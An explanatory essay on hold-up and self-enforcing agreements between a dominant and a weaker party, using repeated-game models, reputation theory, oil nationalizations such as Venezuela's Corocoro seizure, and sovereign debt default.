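# Reputation and repeated dealing as limits on hold-up by a dominant party

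## When a promise holds without an enforcer

In economics, hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made an investment or a concession and cannot take it back. Suppose a mining company spends a billion dollars on a copper mine because a government promised it a low royalty for thirty years. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise the royalty or seize the mine. No court has the power to prevent this. The government is now the dominant party, the side that can break the agreement without the other being able to stop it by force or law. The company is the weaker party, the side that relies on the dominant party's promise. The company had leverage when it could still stay away, but it traded that leverage for the promise, and it now needs the government to have some other reason to keep its word.

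The question comes up wherever power shifts after a deal, whether between rulers and foreign merchants, states and their lenders, or a growing nation and its smaller neighbors. Some writers now ask it about future AI systems that may come to need people less than people need them. Hold-up also does damage when nobody breaks a promise, because a company that fears the government will later demand better terms will build a smaller mine, or none. The government then loses revenue that both sides would have liked it to have. So a government usually wants investors to believe its promises, but it wants this most before the mine exists.

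In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described what economists call the obsolescing bargain, an agreement whose terms erode because one side loses leverage after making its contribution. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how this happens. At the start, the company has more bargaining power because it can choose among several countries and often has skills that the host country lacks. Once it has built, it cannot easily move its assets out of the government's reach, and local firms learn the technology and could replace it. If the project turns out far more profitable than anyone expected, the government sees the profits leave the country and comes to think it made a bad deal. The government then makes new demands, which range from higher taxes to expropriation, the taking of property without agreed compensation.

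Vernon's pattern fits mines and oil wells much better than factories. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in forty-nine developing countries. Bargaining power explained how the subsidiaries fared, but he did not find the built-in loss of bargaining power seen in the extractive industries. A manufacturer can keep bringing new technology, new products and access to export markets. These continuing contributions protect the weaker party after it has invested, because a government that seizes the plant loses them. Eden and colleagues cite a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico that found the opposite shift, with the government strongest at the moment of entry and the companies gaining power once they had tied themselves to local suppliers and dealers.

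### A condition for keeping the promise

Without a court, the weaker party needs a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps because it would lose more later by breaking the agreement than it would gain now. A relational contract is a self-enforcing agreement between parties who deal repeatedly, and it rests on the value of their future dealings. Even court enforcement depends on the incentives of judges and police officers, and Watson (2021) remarks in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement.

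Game theorists analyze such agreements as repeated games, in which the same parties play the same "stage game" every period and can base each move on what happened before. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to a payoff one period later. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the dealings will continue. A ruler who values a payoff next year at 95% of the same payoff this year, but has only an 80% chance of still holding office, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

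Four more quantities are enough to state the dominant party's choice. Honoring the promise pays it h each period. Breaking the promise pays B once, in the period of the breach, and p in each period afterward. Third parties, whom it has not cheated, may also withdraw dealings worth R to it each period. Honoring forever is then worth

h + δh + δ²h + … = h/(1−δ),

and breaking the promise today is worth

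B + δ(p − R)/(1−δ).

The dominant party keeps its word if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

**B − h ≤ δ/(1−δ) × (h − p + R).**

The left side is the extra gain from breach in the current period, and the right side is the loss in every later period, discounted to today. *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023) gives the same comparison in a more general form, with one condition for each party. In a hold-up the weaker party rarely has much to gain from breach, so the dominant party's condition matters most. Solving for δ gives the minimum patience needed for the promise to hold: δ ≥ (B − h)/(B − p + R), provided that h + R > p.

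Suppose B = 40 and p = 2. The last column of the table converts δ into the average number of periods, including the current one, that the dominant party must expect the dealings to last. The conversion assumes that the dominant party discounts future periods only for the risk that the dealings end.

| h (honoring, per period) | R (withdrawn by third parties) | Lowest δ that keeps the promise | Expected periods of dealing |
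|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.79 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 1 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 5 | 0.91 | 10.75 |

In the first row, the dominant party gains 30 by breaking its word and loses 8 in every later period, so even a fairly impatient government would honor the deal. When the weaker party's contribution drops to 4, the later loss is only 2 a period, and the promise holds only if the dominant party expects to be around for a long time. At h = 1 the promise fails, because the dominant party earns more without the weaker party (2) than with it (1), even before counting the 40 it can seize. Patience doesn't help, since a more patient party gives more weight to the extra 1 it would earn in every later period.

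The first three rows rely on bilateral punishment, in which the victim of a breach stops cooperating with the party that broke the agreement. This threat is only as strong as what the victim has left to withhold, and a dominant party is dangerous when that is very little. The fourth row adds third-party punishment, in which parties other than the victim also stop cooperating. The dominant party then loses 5 a period from their withdrawal, so a δ of 0.91 is enough to sustain a promise that no amount of patience could sustain under bilateral punishment alone, even though the victim has no more to withhold than before.

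Chile's nationalization of copper mines owned by two American companies is a rough illustration. According to Eden and colleagues' summary of Theodore Moran's 1973 study, Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad and obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had built no domestic alliances and obtained nothing. R is meant to capture this difference in alliances. But two companies are a small sample, allies can do more than withhold trade, and Kennecott still lost its mine.

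R depends on how outsiders respond to a breach. They have to hear of it, agree that it was a breach, and give up profitable business over it, which may take a coordinated boycott. They also have to think that it concerns them. A breach toward one partner lowers trust among all partners if the reputation is general, but only among partners of the same kind if it is partial, in which case R may be close to zero for everyone else.

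The weaker party can also rescue a failing promise by paying more for it. Fahn and colleagues explain that when the two sides can pay each other, their separate conditions merge into a single condition on their combined gain from the relationship. A weaker party that gains a lot can hand over some of that gain and so raise h. With δ at 0.9 and no third parties, a payment of 4 a period is too small to sustain the promise, while 5.8 is just enough. But a dominant party that collects the extra 1.8 has already extracted better terms from a partner who cannot leave. The relationship survives because the weaker party has submitted to a mild form of hold-up, and a party with nothing more to pay does not have this option.

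### What the folk theorem leaves open

If the condition holds, the dominant party can honor the promise, but the mathematics does not guarantee that it will. The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. It concerns equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Consider any division of payoffs that the players could actually produce and that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others can hold it to in the stage game. Apart from some technical conditions, an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields that division if the players are patient enough. In the proof, everyone follows a plan under the threat that if one player departs from it, the others will hold that player to its worst payoff, either forever or for long enough to wipe out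 the gain.

A great many outcomes pass this test, and exploitation is usually among them. Suppose the weaker party expects a breach whatever the dominant party has done so far, and so withholds whatever it still can. Honoring the promise then earns the dominant party no reward, so it breaks the promise. Each side predicts the other's behavior correctly, and neither gains by changing course alone.

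Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, give a numerical example. A firm chooses between high and low effort, and a new customer each period chooses between a customized product, which is worth buying only if the firm's effort is high, and a standardized one. In each cell, the firm's payoff comes first and the customer's second.

| | Customized product | Standardized product |
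|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort is always better for the firm within a single period, so a game played once ends with low effort and customers choosing the standardized product. If the game repeats without end and the firm is patient enough, any average payoff for the firm between 1 and 2 can arise in equilibrium. The firm earns 2 when it works hard and customers trust it, and 1 when it never works hard and customers never expect it to. Both outcomes are equally valid equilibria, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the better one.

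The theorem also offers a weaker party little protection. It rules out only outcomes that leave a player worse off than the others could force it to be, and for a player that has surrendered all leverage, that minimum may be close to zero.

### Why a known ending is dangerous

All of this assumed that the dealings have no known last period. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study the case where the last period is known, using a game devised by the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store operates in several towns. In one town after another, a possible competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor enters, the store can give way and earn 0, or start a price war and earn −1. If the competitor stays out, the store earns more than 1. Common sense suggests that the store will fight the first entrant or two to frighten off the rest.

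If everyone reasons all the way through, the store never fights and every competitor enters. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to frighten, so it gives way and the competitor enters. In the next-to-last town, a price war could be profitable only by scaring off the last competitor, who will enter anyway, so the store gives way there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

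A promise unravels in the same way if the weaker party has to put something new at risk each period. In the last period, the dominant party has no future dealings to protect and takes whatever the weaker party has put at risk. Expecting this, the weaker party risks nothing in that period. Good behavior in the period before therefore earns no reward, so the promise fails there too, and in each earlier period for the same reason. This argument requires a known end date. If the parties know only that their dealings will end some day, there is no known last period to reason back from, and the risk of an ending merely lowers the discount factor δ. The argument also requires the stage game to have a single equilibrium. If it has several, the parties can reserve the better one for the closing periods as a reward for earlier good behavior.

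The mine differs slightly because the company put its whole stake at risk at the start. A known end date need not make the government break its promise earlier. With B = 40, h = 10 and p = 2, a government whose δ is above 0.79 does best by collecting its 10 each period while the company keeps operating, then seizing the mine in the last period. The government may therefore keep its promise for decades while intending to break it at the end. A company that foresees this should invest only if it can recover its investment before the seizure.

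In practice, people often cooperate in the early rounds of games with a fixed end, even in the prisoners' dilemma, where each player always gains in the short run by defecting. Fahn and colleagues note that researchers have known this since Merrill Flood's experiments in the 1950s. One explanation is that players are unsure what sort of player they are facing.

### Reputation as a belief about type

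Economists use "reputation" in two senses, which Mailath and Samuelson distinguish. In one sense, it is an expectation about how the parties will play. They have settled into an equilibrium in which the dominant party keeps its promises and everyone expects a breach to end the cooperation, so we say that party has a reputation to lose. This use of the word interprets the equilibrium but adds nothing to the analysis. If the parties had settled into the exploitative equilibrium instead, the dominant party would have no good reputation and no way within the model to earn one, because the game after any history is identical to the original game. For the same reason, a firm's record of hard work gives its customers no new grounds to expect hard work in the future.

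In the other sense, a reputation is what outsiders believe about a player's type, meaning its real payoffs or whether it follows some fixed rule. They are unsure of the type and revise their belief as they watch. Kreps and Wilson added a little of this doubt to the chain-store game. Suppose competitors think there is one chance in ten that the store enjoys price wars, and each would gain as much from unopposed entry as it would lose in a fight. Then every competitor stays out until the third from last. If the doubt is only one in a thousand, the first challenge comes from the ninth from last, so a chain of a hundred towns goes unchallenged in ninety-one. An ordinary store, which dislikes price wars, would fight an early entrant because giving way once would reveal that dislike and invite everyone else in. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored many of the same questions in a companion article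 in the same journal issue.

Reputation can therefore work even when the last period is known, but the store's reputation makes others fear it. By the same logic, it would be just as rational for a dominant party to build a reputation for crushing anyone who resists as to build one for keeping its word.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) turned the idea into a general bound. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once. There is some action the long-lived player would most like to commit to in advance. If the opponents give any positive probability, however small, to its being a type that always takes that action, then a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would if it could commit. This result rules out the equilibria that are bad for the patient player, whereas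 the folk theorem allows almost any outcome.

A customer of the firm takes the standardized product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at most 50%. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the firm is a type that always exerts high effort, and an ordinary firm copies that type. Each time a doubtful customer sees high effort, this belief at least doubles, so it passes 50% after at most six such customers. At most six customers can therefore choose the standardized product. Even if those six come first, a firm with δ = 0.99 averages at least 1.88 out of a possible 2 by always exerting high effort, so the equilibrium in which it earns 1 no longer exists.

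The bound applies to the payoff of the long-lived player, which in a hold-up is usually the dominant party. It protects the weaker party only where the commitment the dominant party would most like to make treats the weaker party decently. The firm's customers do well because the firm would most like to commit to high effort, while Selten's competitors get nothing because the store would most like to commit to price wars. The theorem also assumes that each opponent lives for only one period and so gives the best reply to what she expects in that period. When both sides are long-lived, the bound no longer follows, and Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which the reputation effect fails.

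Reputations of this kind also wear out if outsiders cannot see clearly what the player does. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied the same firm-and-customer payoffs, except that customers see only a noisy signal of the firm's effort. High effort makes a good signal more likely, but either a good or a bad signal can follow either level of effort. They proved that an ordinary player cannot permanently maintain a reputation for behavior that would not be an equilibrium of the single-period game, and that the others eventually learn that the player is ordinary.

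This happens because, after a long record, one more bad signal hardly changes anyone's belief. A small lapse therefore does the player almost no harm, so the player lapses. But the lapses add up until others can tell from the record that the player is not committed to the promise. This does not contradict Levine and Fudenberg, whose bound applies to average payoffs as seen from the start of the game, for a player patient enough relative to the opponents' initial doubt. Cripps and colleagues hold the patience and the doubt fixed and ask what happens in the distant future. Their result seems more relevant to someone living under a promise that is already decades old.

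A reputation can last under either of two conditions. The first is that doubt about the player's type keeps renewing itself, for instance because the type changes at random from time to time, as it might when a new government takes office. The second is perfect monitoring, which makes a permanent reputation possible because a single broken promise exposes the player. Outright seizure of a mine is close to perfectly visible, but a slow tightening of safety rules and export permits, each with a plausible excuse, is harder to see. I therefore expect a good name to restrain seizure much better than gradual tightening.

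The wording of a promise can make a breach easier to see. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, imagines a seller whose fruit spoils because the cooling failed in the truck. If she promised good fruit, the accident may damage her reputation even though she did her best. If she promised good fruit or a lower price, her reputation suffers only if she refuses the reduction, and anyone can check whether she gave it. Outsiders can just as easily check whether a government has kept a promise to hold a royalty fixed or pay a stated sum whenever it raises the rate, but they would have to argue over whether it has kept a promise of fair treatment.

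## Host governments and foreign oil companies

Foreign oil companies are as exposed to hold-up as the mining company in the earlier example, because their wells, pipelines and platforms are hardly worth moving.

Venezuela seized the offshore Corocoro oil field eleven years after granting the rights to explore for it. The country had nationalized its oil industry on 1 January 1976 but later let foreign companies back in, and in 1996 it awarded the American company ConocoPhillips the right to explore part of the Gulf of Paria. Test drilling found oil in early 1999. In April 2003 the government gave initial approval to a ConocoPhillips-led consortium that planned to invest about $480 million and pump 55,000 barrels a day within three years.

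Shortly afterward the government withdrew its permission. It objected to the business plan, required the consortium to build the drilling platform in Venezuela, and raised its levy on the field from 1% to 16%. The consortium could not recover what it had spent on exploration, but it had not yet spent most of the $480 million and could still have abandoned the project. It went ahead on the worse terms, and the field began producing in 2007.

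In February 2007 Venezuelan President Hugo Chávez decreed that the state oil company, PDVSA, would take majority control of the foreign-run projects. By then ConocoPhillips could not leave the Corocoro project without giving up the platform there. It refused the terms, and in June the government took over its shares in Corocoro and in two larger projects in the Orinoco belt, a region of very heavy crude oil. Chevron, Total and several other companies accepted the new terms and stayed.

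An investment treaty gave ConocoPhillips access to the World Bank's arbitration center, where a tribunal in 2019 ordered Venezuela to pay about $8.7 billion for the three projects, a figure it later corrected to about $8.5 billion. Venezuela sought an annulment and lost in January 2025. Another tribunal had awarded the company about $2 billion against PDVSA in 2018, and PDVSA agreed to pay only after ConocoPhillips moved to seize PDVSA's oil and terminals in the Caribbean. The tribunals had no power to collect the awards themselves, and by early 2025 ConocoPhillips had received less than a tenth of the total.

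Twenty years after Venezuela's earlier nationalization of its whole oil industry, foreign companies were again willing to invest there. The calculations in the previous section assumed instead that third parties who withdraw never come back. In the fourth example, where the threat of their withdrawal was the only thing sustaining the promise, the lowest sufficient δ was 0.91. If they return after twenty periods, it rises to about 0.94.

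### Paying the government later

In 1994 the economists Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out what kind of agreement a company should offer if it knows all this in advance and still wants the oil. *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints* (Thomas and Worrall, 2010) explains the reasoning in a more general setting.

Each year the company makes an investment that produces output. The company will keep to the agreement, but the government can seize that year's entire output. If it does, the company never invests there again. So the government keeps to the agreement only if this year's payment, plus the discounted value of the payments the company has promised for later years, is at least as large as the output it could seize.

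A larger investment gives the government more to seize, so the income the government has been promised limits how much the company can safely invest. The company could raise this limit by promising more money, but that would reduce its profit. Postponing payments costs the company nothing if both sides discount the future at the same rate, because the government will accept a slightly larger sum next year with the same present value as a dollar this year. The government would lose a postponed payment if it seized the investment next year, whereas a payment already made gives it no reason not to seize the investment. As the postponed payments come closer, the government has more income to lose, and the company can safely invest more.

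In a made-up example, an annual investment of I produces output worth 20√I, and both sides have a discount factor δ of 0.8. Output minus investment is largest when the company invests 100 and produces 200. At signing, the two sides agree on payments to the government with a total present value of 128.

| Year | Investment | Output the government could seize | Payment to the government | Company's profit | Present value of the government's promised income |
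|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 128 | 0 | 87 | 128 |
| 2 | 64 | 160 | 0 | 96 | 160 |
| 3 and after | 100 | 200 | 40 | 60 | 200 |

In every year of the plan in the table, the government's promised income equals the output it could take, so it is barely willing to continue. If the company instead paid the same 128 in equal instalments of 25.6 a year, the promised income would stay at 128 forever, and the company could never invest more than 41. The present value of its profits would be 307, compared with 356 under the plan in the table, and the government would be no better off.

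Thomas and Worrall (2014), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information*, call the postponed income a "growing carrot". Investment has to start small because the government cannot pay in advance. If it could give the company a large deposit in the first year and earn it back later, the company could invest the full amount from the second year on. Governments that invite foreign oil companies in because they are short of capital would struggle to pay such a deposit.

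The plan also depends on the government being as patient as the company. A president who may lose office in two years has little reason to give up revenue now so that a successor can collect more. Thomas and Worrall note that postponement works less well when the party that cannot commit has the lower discount factor. This limitation matters because an impatient government is also the most likely to seize the field.

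A rising government share is therefore weak evidence of hold-up. Vernon's account of the obsolescing bargain attributes the rise to the company's loss of leverage, whereas in this model both sides agreed to it at the start, and the company is better off for it. To tell the two apart, one has to check whether the original agreement included the increase. At Corocoro the government demanded its higher levy before the field had produced any oil, which looks much more like a change of terms than a scheduled reward for patience.

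### When the price of oil rises

An agreement can be well designed for the conditions the parties expected and still fail when conditions change. In *Why Hold-Ups Occur* (1996), the economist Benjamin Klein argued that many hold-ups happen this way. Each agreement has a self-enforcing range, the set of conditions under which both sides would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Within that range, the parties keep the agreement even if prices or costs change. A large enough shock takes them outside it, and one side then breaks an agreement it had intended to keep.

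Suppose that seizing an oil field would bring a government a one-time gain of 200, while its future dealings with the company are worth 300 to it in present value. The government keeps the agreement because seizure would leave it 100 worse off. If the oil price then jumps, the gain from seizure doubles to 400, because the government could sell the oil at the new price. The value of future dealings rises only to 330, since the agreement fixes most of the government's revenue and nobody expects the high price to last. The government would now be 70 better off seizing the field. If both values rise linearly with the price, the government keeps the agreement through the first 59% of the price increase, when both values reach about 318.

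A higher price doesn't always have this effect. If the government expected the price to stay high, and if its revenue rose in proportion, its future dealings would be worth 600 and the agreement would be safer than before. The company is in danger when a price spike looks temporary and the tax doesn't rise with the price. A company that wants protection against booms should therefore prefer a tax rate that rises with the oil price, even though it will pay more in the best years.

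Klein applied the same idea to a dispute in the American car industry, which Malcomson (2010) recounts in *Relational Incentive Contracts*. In 1919 General Motors made a ten-year exclusive agreement to buy car bodies from Fisher Body at Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6%. The agreement worked well until 1924, when General Motors was ordering so many bodies that the markup had become a heavy burden, and Fisher was refusing to pay for a new plant next to the Buick factory in Flint. General Motors eventually bought Fisher. Klein argues that demand had outgrown the pricing formula and that the new plants required more investment than the relationship could support. Other economists dispute his account, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for it.

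The oil example doesn't explain why governments seize oil fields rather than take a payment from the company. The company could save the agreement by paying the government an extra 70 during the boom, and it should be willing to if its stake in the field is worth more than 70. Seizure destroys value if the government runs the field less well than the company did, so both sides should then prefer a payment.

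Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, offer and test an explanation of nationalization. In their model, nationalization is inefficient but still happens when oil prices are high. An earlier version in Russian, *Tseny na neft' i risk natsionalizatsii* (2008), describes why the two sides cannot strike a deal to avoid it, because the government cannot commit to leave the company's property alone and the company cannot commit to pay high taxes. A company could, for example, promise a large share of its boom-time profits and later report smaller profits or shift them to a subsidiary abroad. A government that expects this will take the field while the price is high. The weaker party in a hold-up can therefore lose its whole investment because it cannot commit to keeping its own promises.

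Guriev and colleagues studied nationalizations in the oil industry around the world from 1960 to 2006. They compared country-years with and without a nationalization and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. They measured institutions by the limits on the power of the head of government and by the level of democracy, both from Polity IV, a dataset that scores countries' political systems. In a column for VoxEU, they report that the results hold for both measures and also with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at other times. Within a single country, nationalization was more likely when institutions were weaker, so permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Libya cannot explain the result.

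The price result fits Klein's account, since it suggests that a boom usually adds more to the gain from seizure than to the value of future dealings. But it is less conclusive than it looks, because the world oil price in a given year is the same for every country. Comparing a country with itself over time therefore does not separate the effect of the price from that of anything else happening worldwide in that year. Many governments took over their oil industries in the early 1970s, when prices rose steeply, but they were also copying one another and had just seen that the companies' home governments would not stop them. High prices also increase a government's revenue and so reduce its need for foreign investors and lenders. A boom would then encourage seizure by reducing the harm a bad reputation does to the government, as well as by raising the value of the oil.

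The result on institutions also has two possible explanations. A ruler with few limits on his power may expect to lose office suddenly, and so give little weight to the future. Or a legislature and courts may block a seizure the ruler wants. If the second explanation is right, an enforcer inside the host country protected the companies, and reputation mattered less. Venezuela in 2007 fits both results, since oil prices were more than twice their 2003 level and the president could remake the industry by decree, but it also fits many other accounts of why Chávez acted.

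### Promises from a party with hidden alternatives

The discussion so far has assumed that the company knows what the relationship is worth to the government. In practice, it may not know whether the state oil company could run the field alone or whether a rival investor is already waiting. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac 2012) studies this problem for a firm that promises its workers bonuses that no court will enforce. What a party would lose if the relationship ended limits how much it can credibly promise to pay. Workers can believe a promise of large bonuses from a firm with poor alternatives, because that firm would lose a lot. A firm with good alternatives would lose little, so it wants to appear to have poor ones, get the hard work that large promises inspire, and then refuse to pay.

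Halac shows that in equilibrium the committed firm can never fully prove its commitment through the contract it offers. Any contract generous enough to signal commitment is even more attractive to a firm that plans to break it, because that firm gets the extra effort without paying the bonus. The same doubt applies to a host government that offers an oil company a 1% tax rate. The low rate may mean the government badly needs the company, but a government that expects to raise the rate once the wells are in place would offer it too.

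The workers learn more about the firm from what it pays. If they think a committed firm is unlikely, the best arrangement is for both kinds of firm to make only modest promises that even an uncommitted firm would keep. If they think it likely enough, both kinds promise a lot, and the uncommitted firm eventually defaults. These larger promises, and the effort they motivate, can grow as the workers become more confident. An oil company that begins with one small well may be following this logic as well as that of postponed payments. But Halac also finds that default and breakup can become more likely as the relationship grows, so a long record of good behavior offers some reassurance but no guarantee.

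The incentive to mislead reverses when the other side sets the terms. A firm that badly needs its workers then has reason to pretend it could do without them, so they will ask for less. A government that says it has other investors lined up may be telling the truth or hiding how much it needs the one it is negotiating with.

Halac (2015), in *Investing in a Relationship*, finds that sinking money first can make a firm's promises more credible. A firm buys equipment that earns a return only while it trades with a particular partner. The more the equipment earns, the more the firm would lose in a breakup, and the larger the payments it can credibly promise that partner. The firm may therefore invest more when it relies on informal promises than it would if a court could enforce them. The argument does not apply easily to an oil field, because the field goes on producing after the company has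 left. A new platform increases what the government could take as well as what both sides would gain from cooperation.

Secrecy can protect the investor, since its partner cannot bargain for returns it cannot see. In Halac's model, secrecy raises the total gain when the partner has most of the bargaining power. It lowers the total gain when the investor has most of it, because a partner who cannot see the returns is also unsure how much the investor would lose by cheating, and so works less hard. An oil company facing a dominant government seems to fit the first case, which gives it good reason to hide its profits. But hiding them also makes its promise to pay high taxes in a boom hard to believe, which leads to seizure in the model of Guriev and colleagues.

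### Do the models assume hold-up away?

Under the folk theorem, both exploitation and fair dealing can be equilibria, so economists who study relational contracts usually focus on the best equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for both parties. Kranz (2013) argues in *Relational Contracting, Repeated Negotiations, and Hold-Up* that this choice often removes the hold-up problem before the analysis begins. He later developed the argument with Susanne Goldlücke in *Reconciliating Relational Contracting and Hold-up*.

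In his example, a seller can spend 70 on an investment that creates a surplus of 100. After the seller has invested, the seller and the buyer each demand a share. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for; otherwise there is no trade and both get nothing. Researchers who study hold-up usually assume that the two sides split the surplus equally. The seller would then get back only 50 of the 70 it spent, so it doesn't invest, and both lose a profitable deal.

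The parties can instead choose the best equilibrium by agreeing beforehand that a seller who invests will demand 85 and the buyer 15, and that a seller who fails to invest will get nothing. Once the seller has invested and will demand 85, the buyer can do no better than ask for 15, because a larger demand would leave it with nothing. The seller and the buyer each make 15, and the hold-up problem is gone. This requires no court, and neither side has to be patient, since they trade only once.

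This works because both sides keep treating the old agreement as the guide to what each will demand. Hold-up occurs when the buyer can set that agreement aside and reopen bargaining after the money is spent. Kranz therefore adds a probability that the parties negotiate new terms in any given period. One side, picked at random, then sets the terms and ignores everything about the past except its physical results, such as a plant that has been built.

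In the example, a seller in a fresh negotiation has an even chance of getting all 100 or nothing, and so expects 50 on average. If q is the probability of a fresh negotiation, a seller who expects 85 under the old agreement receives 85(1 − q) + 50q on average, which covers the cost of 70 only if q is below about 43%. Even if the buyer promises the seller the entire surplus, q cannot exceed 60% if the seller is to cover the cost. When the parties negotiate afresh every period, q is 1, the seller expects 50, and the hold-up problem returns in full.

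Kranz's argument matters most for long-lived investments. In a repeated game where today's actions don't change what the parties can do tomorrow, a chance of new negotiations only lowers the discount factor, as a ruler's risk of losing office does. A long-lived investment changes the bargaining itself, because the plant is still there after the old promise lapses. The standard approach implies that a party can gain by making itself permanently more vulnerable, since its partner can then punish it more severely and so has more reason to trust it. If new negotiations are possible, that party must weigh the extra trust against the worse terms it will get when it next bargains from a weak position.

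Changes of government can lead to fresh negotiations. Chávez took office in February 1999, after ConocoPhillips had received its exploration rights from an earlier government, and he had no personal stake in his predecessors' promises. If there is a 10% chance each year that new leaders will treat the old terms as void, a thirty-year promise has about a 4% chance of lasting its full term. Kranz's example also makes the investor's position look too strong in one respect, because the buyer in it gets nothing if the two sides disagree, whereas a government with a competent state oil company still gets the oil.

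### How people behave in a laboratory hold-up

Theory cannot settle which equilibrium people will play, but a laboratory experiment on hold-up gives some evidence. In the experiment, 96 participants acted as buyers or sellers for 100 rounds, in groups of four buyers and four sellers. The computer drew new pairs each round.

The seller first decided whether to produce. If the seller declined, each side earned 2. If the seller produced, the product was high quality 80% of the time, and only the buyer could see the quality. The buyer then offered a high or a low price. For a high-quality product, the high price gave each side 5, and the low price gave the buyer 8.5 and the seller 1.5. The seller could refuse the low price but would then earn only 1. A selfish buyer who plays once therefore always offers the low price, and a seller who expects that should not produce. A seller who cares only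 about money should produce if buyers pay the high price for at least about 18% of high-quality products.

The experimenters compared three sets of rules. In the baseline, a refusal did not hurt the buyer, since the buyer of a high-quality product earned 9 after being refused. Under the retaliation rules, a refusal cut the buyer's earnings to 1. The reputation rules kept the baseline payoffs, but each seller saw how often that round's buyer had offered the high price before deciding whether to produce. A buyer who cheated one seller could then lose business from others, just as a government that seizes one company's field may lose investment from other companies.

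Buyers with a visible record paid the high price for high-quality products significantly more often than buyers in the baseline (p = 0.002). Sellers also invested in production more often when they could see the record, but this evidence is weaker. There were only four groups under each set of rules, and the p-value was 0.086, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. Retaliation increased both fair payment and production more than reputation did. Sellers were best protected when they could hurt the buyer themselves, a power that an oil company loses once the government can run its field.

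The buyers' good reputations did not measurably raise their earnings above those of the baseline buyers, although the experimenters' model had predicted they would. Over the last twenty rounds, buyers with a visible record became less willing to pay the high price, as one would expect with fewer sellers left to impress.

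## Governments that borrow from foreign lenders

A government can cheat a foreign lender without seizing anything, because it already has the money and can just stop paying. The lender can sue, and *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* describes how the law has moved away from "absolute" sovereign immunity, under which nobody could sue a foreign state without its consent. But a judgment is hard to collect when most of the government's property is inside its own borders. In October 2012, a hedge fund that held defaulted Argentine bonds persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship. By the end of the year, an international tribunal had ordered Ghana to release it.

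In the nineteenth century some countries invaded others to enforce debts, but they no longer do (Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis *Quarterly Review*, 1997). *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1998) reports that lenders and their governments have also been reluctant to disrupt a defaulter's trade. Governments have very often broken the written terms of their loans, but Kletzer and Wright found that lenders on average recovered their principal and earned returns that compare well with those on their own governments' bonds. Lenders charge enough interest to cover the defaults they expect, but this works only if governments usually pay a large amount that nobody can force them to pay.

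Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) studied why governments repay foreign lenders in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, and a formal model they published the same year gave what became the standard answer. A country that depends on harvests or copper borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. If it defaults, lenders refuse it new loans, and from then on it must cut its spending whenever its income falls. It therefore repays as long as access to loans is worth more to it than this year's payment. Lenders cap its debt below the level at which it would prefer to default.

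### What a defaulter can do with the money

Bulow and Rogoff (1989) proved in *Sovereign Debt* that this account fails if a government can save and insure itself abroad at market rates after defaulting. The government can then get through a bad year without a loan, so the wish to keep borrowing cannot sustain any lending.

Suppose a government owes 100, the most lenders will ever let it owe, and loans and deposits both carry 5% interest. After a year, it must pay at least 5 from its own revenue to keep its debt from exceeding 100. If it stays at the ceiling, it pays 5 every year forever. If it instead defaults and puts the same 5 a year into a Swiss bank, it has as much left to spend as before, and it also has a growing deposit.

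A government also gains by defaulting if it would otherwise have reduced its debt in good years and borrowed again in bad ones. The table shows a plan of this kind. The defaulter deposits any amount it would have paid its lenders had it honored its debts, and withdraws any amount it would have received from them.

| Year | Debt at year's end if the government keeps paying | Net payment to lenders that year | Deposit at year's end if it defaults in year 1 |
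|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 80 | 25 | 30.25 |
| 3 | 100 | −16 | 15.76 |
| 4 | 60 | 45 | 61.55 |
| 5 | 100 | −37 | 27.63 |

In year 3 the honest government owes 84 and borrows 100, which leaves it 16 to spend. The defaulter withdraws 16 from its deposit, which has grown with interest to 31.76. The deposit never runs out, because after t years it equals 100 × 1.05ᵗ minus what the honest government would then have owed, and that debt is never more than 100. After twenty years the defaulter has at least 165 in the bank and has spent as much each year as it would have if it had repaid.

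The government has to time its default carefully. If it defaulted on a debt of 80 in a year when it had planned to borrow up to 100, it would be 16 short and have no lender to turn to. If it waits until its debt reaches the ceiling of 100, it cannot be caught short, because it will never again need more than it has already put aside. Lenders can work this out, so they won't let the debt reach 100. But the same calculation applies to any lower ceiling, so the only ceiling that would not lead to default is zero.

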